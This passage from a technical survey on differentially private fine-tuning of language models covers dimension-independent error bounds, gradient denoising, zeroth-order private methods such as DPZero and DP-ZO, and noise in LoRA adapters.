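The sum is a kind of effective dimension, in which a sharp direction counts as 1 and a very flat one as almost nothing. With η = 0.1, 1,000 steps and curvatures of 1/k², the sum is about 28, compared with 7 billion if all the curvatures equal 1. Taking 100 times as many steps would raise it from 28 to only about 280.

### Linear models with low-rank data

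Theorists first proved bounds that don't depend on d for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. In these models, the loss on a record depends on the parameters θ only through their inner product ⟨θ, x⟩ with the record's features x. Jain and Thakurta showed in 2014 that the two methods of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which add noise to the finished weights or to the loss, can have an excess risk of order 1/(ε√n) for these models.

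*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proved a finer result for noisy gradient descent on generalized linear models. In these models, each record's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector, so all the gradients lie in the span of the feature vectors. The dimension of that span, r (the rank of the data), is at most the smaller of n and d. Noise outside the span doesn't change the model's output on any training record, so it affects neither the loss nor later gradients.

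The proof follows the standard analysis of gradient descent but measures distance to the best parameters only within the span. There the noise has an expected squared length of r times its variance per parameter, instead of d times. The result is

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; \frac{G\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert\,\sqrt{1 + 2r\log(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

where G limits the length of each gradient and ‖θ*‖ is the length of the best parameter vector within the span. Consider a classifier with a million word features and 10,000 training records, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The rank is at most 10,000, so the bound is about 5% of G‖θ*‖. Putting d in place of r would give 53%.

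The result holds only if the parameters can take any value. If the algorithm must keep them within distance 1 of the origin, the noise soon carries them far outside that ball, mostly in useless directions. Scaling the vector back to length 1 then shrinks the useful part too. This is why the 2014 worst-case bound still applies to low-rank data when the parameters are restricted.

Song and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a factor of √log(1/δ), so in the worst case the error added by privacy grows with √r. They then extended the analysis to non-convex losses and clipping, both of which matter for neural networks. Without convexity, noisy gradient descent on a smooth loss of this form still finds a point where the gradient is small, at a rate that depends on r and not on d. With clipping, it minimizes a modified convex loss at a similar rate, though a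 low clipping threshold can move the minimum far from that of the original loss.

### From rank to curvature

Rank is a crude measure because it counts a direction fully even if the gradients have almost no component along it. Real text data can easily have a rank close to n. *Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization* (Ma, Marinov and Zhang, 2022) replaced the rank with the trace of the Hessian, which weights each direction by its curvature.

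They treated DP-SGD as a Langevin algorithm, a method that physicists and statisticians use to draw random samples from a distribution. Noisy training doesn't settle at one point but ends up somewhere in a cloud around the minimum. If the cloud has variance β in every direction, the extra loss is of order β·tr(H), for the same reason as in the one-step calculation. For a single pass over the data, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the excess risk for unseen data is

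$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\eta_0} + \eta_0\right) \;+\; \frac{\eta_0^2\;\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here w is the parameter vector used for comparison, η₀ sets the scale of the steps, and H is at least as large as the curvature at any parameter value. Only the part with ε is due to privacy.

In logistic regression, the Hessian is an average of the matrices xxᵀ, each weighted by at most 1/4. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the Hessian's trace is at most 1/4, regardless of the number of features. The error added by privacy noise is then of order 1/(nε²), which stays below the sampling error of 1/√n as long as ε is above n^(−1/4). For 10,000 records, ignoring constants, that threshold is 0.1.

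This result depends largely on the limit on the length of the feature vectors, because the trace would grow with d if each added feature made them longer. Ma and colleagues also assumed a smooth, convex loss and unrestricted parameters, and left the restricted case open.

### Restricted Lipschitz continuity

In 2022, Li, Liu and colleagues gave a condition on the gradients instead of the curvature. The two are related because, for a quadratic loss, the gradient along a direction equals the curvature in that direction times the distance from the minimum. Gradients therefore tend to be small in flat directions.

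Their condition limits how much of the gradient lies outside the best k directions. A loss is restricted Lipschitz continuous with coefficients G₀, G₁, …, G_d if for every k there is a k-dimensional subspace, with projection P_k, such that

$$\lVert (I - P_k)\,\nabla L(\theta)\rVert \;\le\; G_k \qquad \text{for every } \theta$$

The coefficient G₀ is the ordinary limit G on the length of the gradient, and G_d is zero. For a linear model with data of rank r, every coefficient from G_r onwards is zero. In general the coefficients may shrink gradually and reach zero only at k = d.

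Each record's loss must be convex with gradients no longer than G₀, while the coefficients describe the average loss. The theorem then holds for any choice of k:

$$\text{excess risk} \;\lesssim\; \frac{G_0 D\sqrt{k\log(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon} \;+\; D\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{J} j^2\, 2^j\, G_{2^{j-1}k}^2}$$

D is now the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, J is about log₂(d/k), and ≲ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. The fraction is the worst-case bound with k in place of d. The rest is the error added by the part of the gradient outside the k directions. Unlike methods that project the gradient onto a chosen subspace, DP-SGD doesn't require identifying those directions. It adds noise to every parameter as usual, and the only change to the algorithm is a weak pull back towards the starting point.

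If the coefficients fall at least as fast as

$$G_k \le G_0\, k^{-c} \qquad \text{with } c > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

then the best choice of k gives

$$\text{excess risk} \;\lesssim\; G_0 D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)}$$

and d has disappeared. With 10,000 records, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and c = 1, the best k is about 190 and the bound is about 0.5% of G₀D, ignoring constants. For 7 billion parameters, the worst-case formula would give 31 times G₀D, which rules out nothing.

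The proof has to account for the parameters' drift in flat directions. For a convex loss, the excess loss at any step is at most the inner product of the gradient with the displacement from the best parameters. Splitting the space into the k main directions and the rest may not make this bound small. In the remaining directions the gradient is short, but noise has moved the parameters a distance of order √d, so the product of the two lengths can still be large.

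Li, Liu and colleagues instead split the space into blocks of about k, 2k, 4k directions and so on. From one block to the next, the squared displacement due to noise doubles and, if G_k falls as k^(−c), the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of 2^(2c). The product of the two shrinks only if 2c is greater than 1, which gives the condition c > 1/2.

They tested the theory on a convex problem, finding a private median of 10,000 points at ε = 2 while increasing the number of dimensions, d. The error grew with d when every dimension had equal weight, but stayed almost constant when the weights fell as 1/√k or 1/k. Those weights correspond to c = 1/4 and c = 1/2, neither of which meets the theorem's condition, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. But the theorem also allows DP-SGD a number of steps that grows slightly faster than d, which for billions of parameters is far more than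 anyone could run.

### Where fine-tuning gradients lie

Li, Liu and colleagues then examined the gradients of a real language model. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, to classify film reviews (SST-2) at ε = 8. They used infilling and trained only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, which still left about 7 million trained parameters. Accuracy was about 90% with privacy and 92% without.

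They continued private training for 2,000 steps and saved the average clipped gradient at each step, before adding noise. The singular values of the saved gradients measure how much of them lies along each of their main directions. The kth largest singular value was roughly proportional to k^(−0.6).

To find out how many of these directions the model needed, they repeated the private training but kept only the part of each gradient in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions, while still adding noise to all 7 million parameters. With 100 directions, the model regained its original accuracy. So nearly all of the noise fell in directions the model didn't need for learning, and it still reached about 90%. This was an analysis rather than a private training method, because the directions came from gradients without noise.

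The singular values fell at similar rates for RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which had about 14 million and 50 million trained parameters, and for a small GPT-2 model on E2E. Leaving out the first 300 steps, when gradients are largest, didn't change the pattern.

When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced infilling with a new, randomly initialized output layer, training in 100 directions became unreliable. Some runs reached about 90% accuracy, while others stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. They suspected that the random layer was the cause. Infilling had also raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on SST-2 under private training by six points in the 2021 experiments. A new output layer may require learning in more directions, though neither experiment tested this directly.

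Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't fully verify their condition, even near the final parameters. The exponent of 0.6 can't be checked directly against c > 1/2 because it describes a different quantity. A singular value measures the gradients along one direction, whereas G_k bounds the whole part of a gradient outside the top k directions. If the k^(−0.6) trend held for all 2,000 saved gradients, the top 100 directions would contain about 80% of their total squared length, and the remainder of a typical gradient would be 45% as long as the gradient itself. The coefficients must also hold at every parameter value, but the experiment sampled only one path. The retraining result is therefore better evidence than the fitted exponent.

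### Noise inside a weight matrix

Dadsetan and Rudzicz approached the question through random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large matrices with random entries. The gradient for one layer is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple components

$$\lambda_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \lambda_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each uᵢ and vᵢ has length 1, and the singular value λᵢ is the strength of component i. The squared strengths add up to the squared length of the matrix.

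Noise with standard deviation s on every entry of a d_out by d_in matrix has total length s√(d_out·d_in), but its strongest component has a strength of only about s(√d_out + √d_in). For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and s = 0.001, the total length is 4.1 and the greatest strength is 0.13, because the noise is spread across thousands of weak components.

The gradients of language models, by contrast, have a few strong components. Random matrix theory gives a threshold for when such a component remains visible in the noise:

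$$\lambda > s\,(d_{\text{out}}\, d_{\text{in}})^{1/4}$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.064. The table applies the theory's formulas to this layer. Alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between the true u and the nearest one in the noisy matrix; 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Strength in the true gradient | Strength after noise | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.128 (same as pure noise) | 0 |
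| 0.07 | 0.129 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.98 |

A gradient of length 0.5 is an eighth as long as the noise in this layer. It still stands out clearly if all of it is in one component, but if it were spread evenly over 4,096 components, each would have a magnitude of 0.008 and none would be distinguishable from the noise.

Even a concentrated gradient can be lost in the noise in a very large model, because clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, not each layer's share. Suppose a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 200 such layers, with one component in each. Each component then has a strength of 0.071, barely above the threshold. With 300 layers it would be 0.058, and a single step would give almost no information about the gradient's direction in any layer, though averaging over steps could still recover it.

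### Removing noise from the gradient

If a few strong components carry the signal, a program can remove much of the noise after adding it. Dadsetan and Rudzicz do this separately for each matrix at every step. They discard components that are no stronger than pure noise, shrink the others using a formula that Shabalin and Nobel published in 2013, and then rescale the matrix to the length it had before denoising. If even the strongest component barely exceeds the noise, they leave the matrix unchanged. The method uses only the noisy gradient and the known value of s, so it counts as post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. It added less than 1% to training time.

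They tested it with LoRA on RoBERTa at ε = 6.7, with 400 training steps. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-base in percent.

| Task | Step 200, plain | Step 200, denoised | Step 400, plain | Step 400, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| MNLI | 41.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| QNLI | 50.3 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| QQP | 70.2 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 83.2 |

Denoising mainly sped up learning. For RoBERTa-large, the gains at step 400 were all below one point, and on QNLI the denoised model was 0.4 points behind, though not significantly so in statistical terms. With equal computing time on SST-2 and MNLI, the method also beat DOPPLER and DiSK, which reduce noise by combining gradients from successive steps.

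The large gains halfway through training depend partly on the clipping threshold C, which was 10 in these runs. On SST-2, denoised training had reached 90.1% after 150 steps, when plain training was still close to guessing. With C = 0.1, the gap at step 150 was only 0.4 points. Denoising also helped at this lower threshold, but for a shorter time. At step 100, the denoised model had reached 89.5%, while the plain one had not started to learn.

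For newer models, Dadsetan and Rudzicz reported scores from early in training, after the first 50 of 400 steps. On E2E, denoising raised the BLEU score from 23.2 to 37.4 for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 40.0 to 40.9 for one with 4 billion.

In these results, removing noise outside the gradient's main directions helped, which suggests that this noise is not entirely harmless. But part of the gain may come from restoring each matrix to its noisy length, which enlarges the remaining signal and so acts like a higher learning rate in the useful directions. All of these tests used LoRA's thin matrices, so they don't show how well denoising works on full weight matrices.

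### When extra parameters cost nothing

In *Privacy for free in the overparameterized regime*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied models with many more parameters than training records. They used the random features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the second layer is trained. With a squared loss, this model is simple enough to analyse exactly and still shares some behaviour with deep networks.

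Let q be the number of inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and d the number of trained parameters, as before. The theorem compares noisy gradient descent, using all the records at every step, with ordinary gradient descent on the same model. It requires n to lie well above q and well below q^1.5, and d to be at least of order n². Leaving out logarithms, the difference in loss on unseen data is then at most of order

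$$\frac{q}{n\,\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{n}{q^{3/2}}}$$

The number of parameters doesn't appear, and all three terms approach zero as q and n grow within the permitted range.

Only q/(nε) comes from the noise, and a short calculation explains why d cancels. Let τ be the number of steps times the learning rate. By the end of training, the accumulated noise on each parameter has a variance of about C²τ²/(n²ε²). A prediction sums over d features of roughly constant size, so the noise in the prediction has a variance d times as large. In a wider model the gradients are longer, and C² must grow in proportion to d. But longer gradients also let the model learn faster, so τ can shrink in proportion to q/d. Multiplying these together gives

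$$d \cdot \frac{d\,(q/d)^2}{n^2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{q^2}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

whose square root is the noise term. The wider model tolerates the noise because it can stop training sooner. Stopping early does little harm because the model learns what it needs in about q main directions, and it learns those first.

The "free" in the title refers to surplus data. Between q and q^1.5 records, the test error of ordinary training barely changes, so records beyond roughly the first q add little accuracy, but private training can use them to average out its noise. An organisation with only just enough data for ordinary training would have no surplus.

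Bombari and Mondelli found the predicted pattern in simulations with 100 inputs and 2,000 records. As the model grew, the private test loss fell steadily and levelled off near the non-private one. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the accuracy of a network with two trained layers also rose with width and then levelled off. The theorem does not cover the MNIST test, because 50,000 records is more than q^1.5 for images of this size and the networks had far fewer than n² parameters. The effect may therefore be more general than the proof.

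The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for real datasets. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 records with about 3,000 inputs each, the three terms at ε = 1 are about 0.06, 0.25 and 0.54 even without the logarithms, and the full bound multiplies the noise term by the fifth power of log n. The theorem is useful as a counterexample to the belief that more parameters must make private training worse. The older bounds could not provide a counterexample for this model because its feature vectors get longer as it widens. The Hessian's trace therefore grows with d, and the rank-based bounds guarantee no better performance than a model that always outputs zero.

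### Problems in which every direction matters

All of these favourable results assume some structure. Song and colleagues had suggested that removing the restriction on the parameters might be enough to avoid the worst-case bound for general convex losses. Liu and Lu proved in *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM* (2021) that removing it is not enough.

They showed how to turn any hard problem with restricted parameters into an equally hard one without the restriction. They extended the loss beyond the permitted set so that it rises with distance from the set at the maximum rate, G. An algorithm may output parameters outside the set, but moving them to the nearest permitted point never increases the loss. The move is post-processing, so the moved parameters are just as private. An algorithm that did well on the new problem would therefore also do well on the old one, which the existing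 lower bound rules out.

Liu and Lu also gave a concrete example. Each record z is a list of d zeros and ones, and the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between θ and z:

$$\ell(\theta; z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\theta_j - z_j|$$

To minimize the average loss, an algorithm has to find the majority value in every column. A proof using fingerprinting codes shows that any private algorithm has an excess risk of order √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) on some dataset, relative to the largest possible differences in loss. This is the same rate as for restricted parameters.

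The example violates each of the favourable conditions. The loss has sharp corners, so Ma and colleagues' bound for smooth losses doesn't apply. The gradient can have an entry of +1 or −1 for every parameter, which makes G_k equal to √(d − k). With a million parameters, setting aside the best 100,000 directions would still leave 95% of the gradient's maximum length. This lower bound is consistent with the theorem on restricted Lipschitz continuity, which Daogao Liu also co-wrote, because dimension hurts when the loss depends about equally on every direction but need not when a few directions dominate.

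### From convex theory to transformers

Fine-tuning a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, satisfies few of the theorems' assumptions. The loss isn't convex, so its curvature can be negative in some directions and changes as the parameters move. The one-step calculation still holds approximately for small steps, but no fixed H describes a whole run. Most of the theorems also assume that gradients are limited in length without clipping, but real training clips them to enforce a limit, which introduces bias.

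Adam is a smaller obstacle. It multiplies the noisy gradient by a diagonal matrix P. Dadsetan and Rudzicz find that, for one such step on a quadratic loss, the harm from noise depends on tr(PHP) instead of tr(H). At typical privacy settings the noise makes the entries of P nearly equal, so the same directions matter as without Adam.

Concentrated gradients also occur outside fine-tuning. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer reported in 2018 that the gradients of image classifiers in ordinary training settle into a small subspace, spanned by the directions of highest curvature. Yu and colleagues' gradient embedding method relied on similar concentration in networks trained from scratch. Yet in the 2021 experiments on E2E, privacy harmed a randomly initialized GPT-2 far more than a pretrained one of the same size. Concentration alone can't explain that difference unless pretraining makes the gradients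 much more concentrated, and Li, Liu and colleagues did not measure concentration in a randomly initialized model for comparison.

Their theorem suggests another reason. The excess risk is proportional to D, the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. A pretrained model probably starts much closer to a good solution, so it can reach it in fewer or smaller steps and accumulate less noise.

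## Adding noise to one number instead of a vector (2023–2026)

If a model's loss depends mainly on a few directions, training can make progress without computing a gradient. Zeroth-order methods measure how the loss changes along one random direction at a time. Each example contributes a single number, so a private version clips one number per example and adds noise to one number per step instead of d.

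### Training with forward passes only

In 2023, Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which fine-tunes language models in this way. At each step, the program draws a random vector u with d entries and an average squared length of d. It runs the model twice on each example i, once with the weights nudged to θ + μu and once with θ − μu, where μ is a small constant. The difference in loss gives the slope along u:

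$$a_i = \frac{L_i(\theta+\mu u) - L_i(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu} \;\approx\; \langle u, g_i\rangle$$

The program then averages the slopes over the batch, multiplies that average by η and u, and subtracts the result from the weights. The average of these updates over many random directions equals an ordinary gradient step.

Ordinary training stores the intermediate results of the forward pass to compute the gradient, and then stores the gradient. MeZO needs neither, and it can regenerate u from a random seed instead of storing it. *DPZERO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model with zeroth-order methods, while methods that compute gradients run out of memory above 6.7 billion parameters, even if they train only a few added parameters.

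### DPZero and DP-ZO

Zhang and colleagues made this kind of training private. One step of their algorithm, DPZero, works as follows.

1. Draw u uniformly from all vectors of length √d.
2. Compute the slope aᵢ for each of the n training records.
3. Clip each slope to the range from −C to C.
4. Average the clipped slopes and add one draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $4C\sqrt{2T\log(e+\varepsilon/\delta)}/(n\varepsilon)$.
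5. Multiply the result by ηu and subtract it from the weights.

The direction u doesn't depend on the data, so it can be public, and multiplying the noisy average by u is post-processing. In DP-SGD, leaving a direction free of noise would reveal the gradient's component in that direction. DPZero's update is always a multiple of u, whatever the data, so directions perpendicular to u need no noise.

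Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024) independently developed almost the same algorithm, DP-ZO, in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*. Both methods protect privacy at the level of a single training record.

| | DPZero | DP-ZO |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | length exactly √d | independent normal entries |
| Records used per step | all | a random batch |
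| Neighbouring datasets | one record replaced | one record added or removed |
| Largest change in the clipped sum | 2C | C |
| Noise | Gaussian | Gaussian or Laplace |

The methods are even more similar in practice, because Zhang and colleagues drew directions from a normal distribution and used small batches in their experiments. Tang and colleagues' objection that DPZero adds twice the necessary noise holds only under their definition of neighbouring datasets.

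Laplace noise gives pure differential privacy (δ = 0), but it must scale with the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. That sum can reach C√d for a gradient of length C with d entries, but only C for a single number. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model at a pure ε of 4, using 1,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension task. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 46.2 to 73.5. DP-SGD with Laplace noise reached only about 47, even at ε = 15.

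Both teams wondered whether the random direction alone provides enough privacy without added noise. Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan (2025), in *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent*, proved that it does not. In their counterexample, the loss is zero everywhere unless the data include one particular record. The weights almost certainly move if that record is present and never move otherwise, so an attacker who sees the update can tell whether the record was included. Tang and colleagues had also found leakage in practice. Without noise, a membership attack ranked a planted training record above an unseen one 71% of the time. At ε = 4 this fell to 56%, close to guessing.

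### Where the dimension returns

In the earlier worked example, the noise-batch ratio σC/B was 0.001. If the average gradient has length 1, a slope is typically around 1 and the noise on it is 0.001, however many parameters the model has. The measurement is precise but contains little information about the gradient, because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length.

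The one-step calculation for a quadratic loss shows what this costs. Let g be the average gradient, s the standard deviation of the noise on the average slope, and H the matrix of curvatures. Ignoring clipping, and with normal directions, the expected loss after one step is

$$L(\theta) - \eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Bigl(\lVert g\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + 2\,g^{\top}Hg + s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\Bigr)$$

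The noise term, s²·tr(H), is the same as in DP-SGD. Multiplying one noisy number by u spreads the noise over all d weights, and the resulting noise vector is about as long as DP-SGD's at the same σ, C and B. Zeroth-order training also has the term ‖g‖²·tr(H), which comes from the random direction and would be there even without privacy. In the example, this term is a million times larger than the noise term.

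Suppose the gradient lies along a direction of curvature 1, so that the best noiseless gradient step lowers the loss by 0.5. If the kth curvature is 1/k², the best zeroth-order step lowers it by 0.14. If all 7 billion curvatures equal 1, the zeroth-order step lowers the loss by about one seven-billionth as much as the noiseless gradient step, while DP-SGD lowers it by about one seven-thousandth as much. Zeroth-order training is already slow without privacy noise, so adding the noise may slow it little further.

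### The convergence theorem

If private gradient descent uses a zeroth-order estimate in place of the gradient and adds noise to all d entries, its error bound is proportional to d√d. DPZero removes one factor of √d by adding noise to a single number, and another by lowering the clipping threshold. A slope can be as large as √d times the gradient's length if u lines up with the gradient, but this is so unlikely that a threshold nearly independent of d almost never clips a slope.

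The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each record's loss has gradients no longer than G and curvature no greater than h.
- A single matrix H bounds the curvature of the average loss, positive or negative, at every parameter value. Its largest eigenvalue is at most h, and its trace is at most r times that eigenvalue. The number r is the effective rank.
- The average loss stays within a fixed bound during training.

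The loss need not be convex. For a parameter vector picked at random from those visited during training, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; K\,\frac{\sqrt{r\log(e+\varepsilon/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

The factor K depends on G, h and the initial loss, and grows with the logarithm of d. If the kth curvature is proportional to 1/k, r is about 23 for a model with 7 billion parameters. If all the curvatures are equal, r equals d and the bound again grows with √d. DPZero also needs about r times as many steps as private gradient descent to reach the same error.

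The constants are too large for the theorem to guarantee much on small datasets. K is at least 64G² times a logarithm that is around 50 in this example. The squared gradient can never exceed G², and at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem's bound doesn't fall below G² until there are about 60,000 records. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on 512 examples per class, so the theorem suggests how the error scales but doesn't guarantee their results.

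### Accuracy, memory and steps

Zeroth-order private training uses less memory and needs no per-example gradients, but it takes more steps and is often less accurate. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' accuracies, in percent, for RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters). AdamW is a variant of Adam, SNLI is an inference task like MNLI, and TREC is a task of sorting questions by topic.

| Method | ε | SST-2 | SNLI | MNLI | TREC |
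|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | no privacy | 93.1 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 95.9 |
| DP-AdamW | 6 | 91.6 | 81.5 | 76.3 | 89.9 |
| DP-AdamW | 2 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 |
| MeZO | no privacy | 92.5 | 80.4 | 69.2 | 88.9 |
| DPZero | 6 | 92.2 | 77.8 | 67.4 | 87.6 |
| DPZero | 2 | 91.8 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 82.0 |

DPZero did slightly better than DP-AdamW on SST-2 but was about 8 to 9 points behind on MNLI. It used 2.8 gigabytes of memory on SST-2, compared with 18.0 for DP-AdamW and 11.0 for DP-AdamW with LoRA. Each DPZero step took 0.35 seconds, compared with 2.12 for DP-AdamW, but DPZero ran for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, so it took about 58 minutes in total and DP-AdamW took about 35. These timings depend heavily on the software.

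DPZero's accuracy on MNLI at ε = 6 is only 1.8 points below that of non-private MeZO, but the MeZO baseline was probably undertrained. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained MeZO to convergence in *Unlocking the Power of Differentially Private Zeroth-order Optimization for Fine-tuning LLMs*, and it reached 79.8%, which widens the gap to 12.4 points. A private run can't simply continue for longer, because extra steps require more noise to keep the same ε.

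Tang and colleagues tested larger models from Meta's OPT family on 1,000 SQuAD examples at ε = 1. The table gives F1 scores. A dash means no result, usually because DP-SGD did not fit on one 80-gigabyte processor without further engineering.

| Parameters | DP-ZO, LoRA | DP-SGD, LoRA | DP-ZO, all weights | DP-SGD, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 75.3 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 80.3 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
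| 6.7 billion | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 | – |
| 13 billion | 82.3 | 82.1 | 82.2 | – |
| 66 billion | 84.1 | – | – | – |

With LoRA, the two methods were about equally good. When both trained all the weights, DP-SGD was ahead by about 2.6 points.

DP-ZO's memory advantage is largest for long texts. Full fine-tuning of the 2.7-billion-parameter model on 512-token texts took 51 gigabytes with DP-SGD, 40 with ghost clipping (which avoids storing per-example gradients), and 12 with DP-ZO. DP-SGD with LoRA took 18. At 2,048 tokens, every version of DP-SGD ran out of memory, while DP-ZO needed 16 gigabytes. These runs did not use gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that would narrow the gap by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

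DP-ZO gains less from additional data than DP-SGD does. On QNLI with RoBERTa-base at ε = 3, DP-ZO reached 76.2% accuracy with 1,000 examples, compared with 73.3% for DP-SGD. With all 104,743 examples, DP-SGD rose to 87.4% and DP-ZO only to 79.9%. Zeroth-order training without privacy reached 80.0%, so the random directions, rather than the noise, limited DP-ZO's accuracy in this test.

### Combining several directions

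DPZero's theorem relies on clipping being rare, but Bao and colleagues found that the thresholds used in practice clip a substantial share of the slopes. In some batches, clipping even reversed the sign of the sum, so the step went in the wrong direction.

DP-AggZO draws K random directions per step and collects each example's K slopes in a vector. It clips the length of each vector, sums the clipped vectors over the batch, and adds noise to each of the K totals. A single slope can be large or small by chance, but with K = 64 directions drawn from a normal distribution, the length of an example's slope vector varies by only about 9%. That length is therefore nearly proportional to the length of the example's gradient, so DP-AggZO clips almost the same quantity as DP-SGD.

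With K = 256, RoBERTa-large fine-tuned with DP-AggZO reached 75.0% on MNLI at ε = 2, compared with 62.7% for DPZero and 73.5% for Bao and colleagues' own DP-AdamW run. With K = 64, OPT-1.3B scored 78.3 on SQuAD, compared with 72.3 for DPZero and 78.0 for DP-AdamW. Most of these results come from one random seed, and scores typically varied by about a point between seeds, so the small leads over DP-AdamW could be chance, but the gains over DPZero are too large to be. DP-AggZO needs no more memory than DPZero, but at K = 64 it takes two to three times as much computation overall.

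### Small privacy budgets and newer models

Gong and Li (2025), in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, found that zeroth-order methods lose less accuracy than DP-SGD as ε shrinks. They also used public data to choose better directions. One of their methods computes k gradients on public examples and draws random directions only from the space they span, so the search has k dimensions instead of d. All three methods beat DPZero on four image and text tasks. At small ε, they also beat gradient-based private methods that used public data. Gong and Li's methods require public data similar to the private records, and a clinic or bank may not have any.

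*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested DPZero and DP-AggZO on Llama-3.1-8B, training all the weights on 1,000 records. At ε = 2, DPZero reached 92.9% on SST-2 and an F1 score of 88.4 on SQuAD, while DP-AggZO with K = 16 reached 93.8% and 88.0. Zeroth-order training without privacy reached 92.4% and 89.0, so the private methods scored at most about a point below it. The comparison did not include DP-SGD.

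Results at stricter privacy budgets conflict. Ertan and colleagues found that DPZero performed at or near chance with OPT-1.3B on SST-2 at every ε below 1, while Bao and colleagues had reported 90.3% accuracy with RoBERTa-large at ε = 0.5. The two studies used different models. Ertan and colleagues also ran DPZero with settings taken from DP-AggZO, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure.

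Their own method, PACZero, reached about 90% in the same OPT-1.3B test, but under a weaker privacy guarantee. At each step, it computes the average slope for each of 128 overlapping subsets of a pool of records, then releases a single bit that determines whether the weights move forwards or backwards along the random direction. The guarantee hides which subset the model was trained on but does not limit what the model reveals about the pool itself.

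Zeroth-order training also depends on prompts that make the task resemble pretraining. *Position* (2026) compared several non-private methods on Gemma2-2B, and most lost a lot of accuracy without such prompts, which ordinary fine-tuning does not need. A developer whose task is hard to phrase as text completion may therefore get much worse results than these benchmarks suggest.

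## Adapters and other ways to train fewer parameters (2021–2026)

Zeroth-order training adds noise to only one number or a few numbers per step, but it learns slowly because each step explores so few directions. A more common approach keeps ordinary gradients and trains fewer parameters. If a developer applies LoRA at rank 8 to two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, the number of trained parameters is

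$$32 \times 2 \times 8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 4{,}194{,}304$$

At the same σ, C and batch size, the length of the noise vector is proportional to √d. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model gives a √d of about 84,000, while LoRA gives 2,048 here, so LoRA's noise vector is about 41 times shorter.

At rank 8, LoRA can change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix only by adding a matrix of rank 8 or less. If the task needs a higher-rank change, the model will be less accurate however little noise is added. The factor of 41 describes only the noise on LoRA's two thin matrices. The model uses their product, and multiplying them changes the noise.

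### Noise inside the product

In the formulas below, B is LoRA's matrix again, not the batch size. Let N₁ and N₂ be the noise that one training step adds to B and A, with standard deviation ω on each entry. (For DP-SGD, ω is the learning rate times the noise-batch ratio.) The model then uses

$$(B+N_1)(A+N_2) = BA + N_1A + BN_2 + N_1N_2$$

The last term is noise multiplied by noise. The two before it are noise multiplied by the current matrices, so they get longer as A and B grow. The expected squared lengths are

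$$\mathbb{E}\lVert N_1A + BN_2\rVert^2 = \omega^2\left(d_{\text{out}}\lVert A\rVert^2 + d_{\text{in}}\lVert B\rVert^2\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert N_1N_2\rVert^2 = \omega^4\, r\, d_{\text{out}}\, d_{\text{in}}$$

In *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated that, for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with r = 8 and σ = 0.99, the norm of the noise-times-noise term is about three times that of the noise in full fine-tuning. They suggested this could explain why LoRA doesn't clearly beat full private fine-tuning despite training far fewer parameters.

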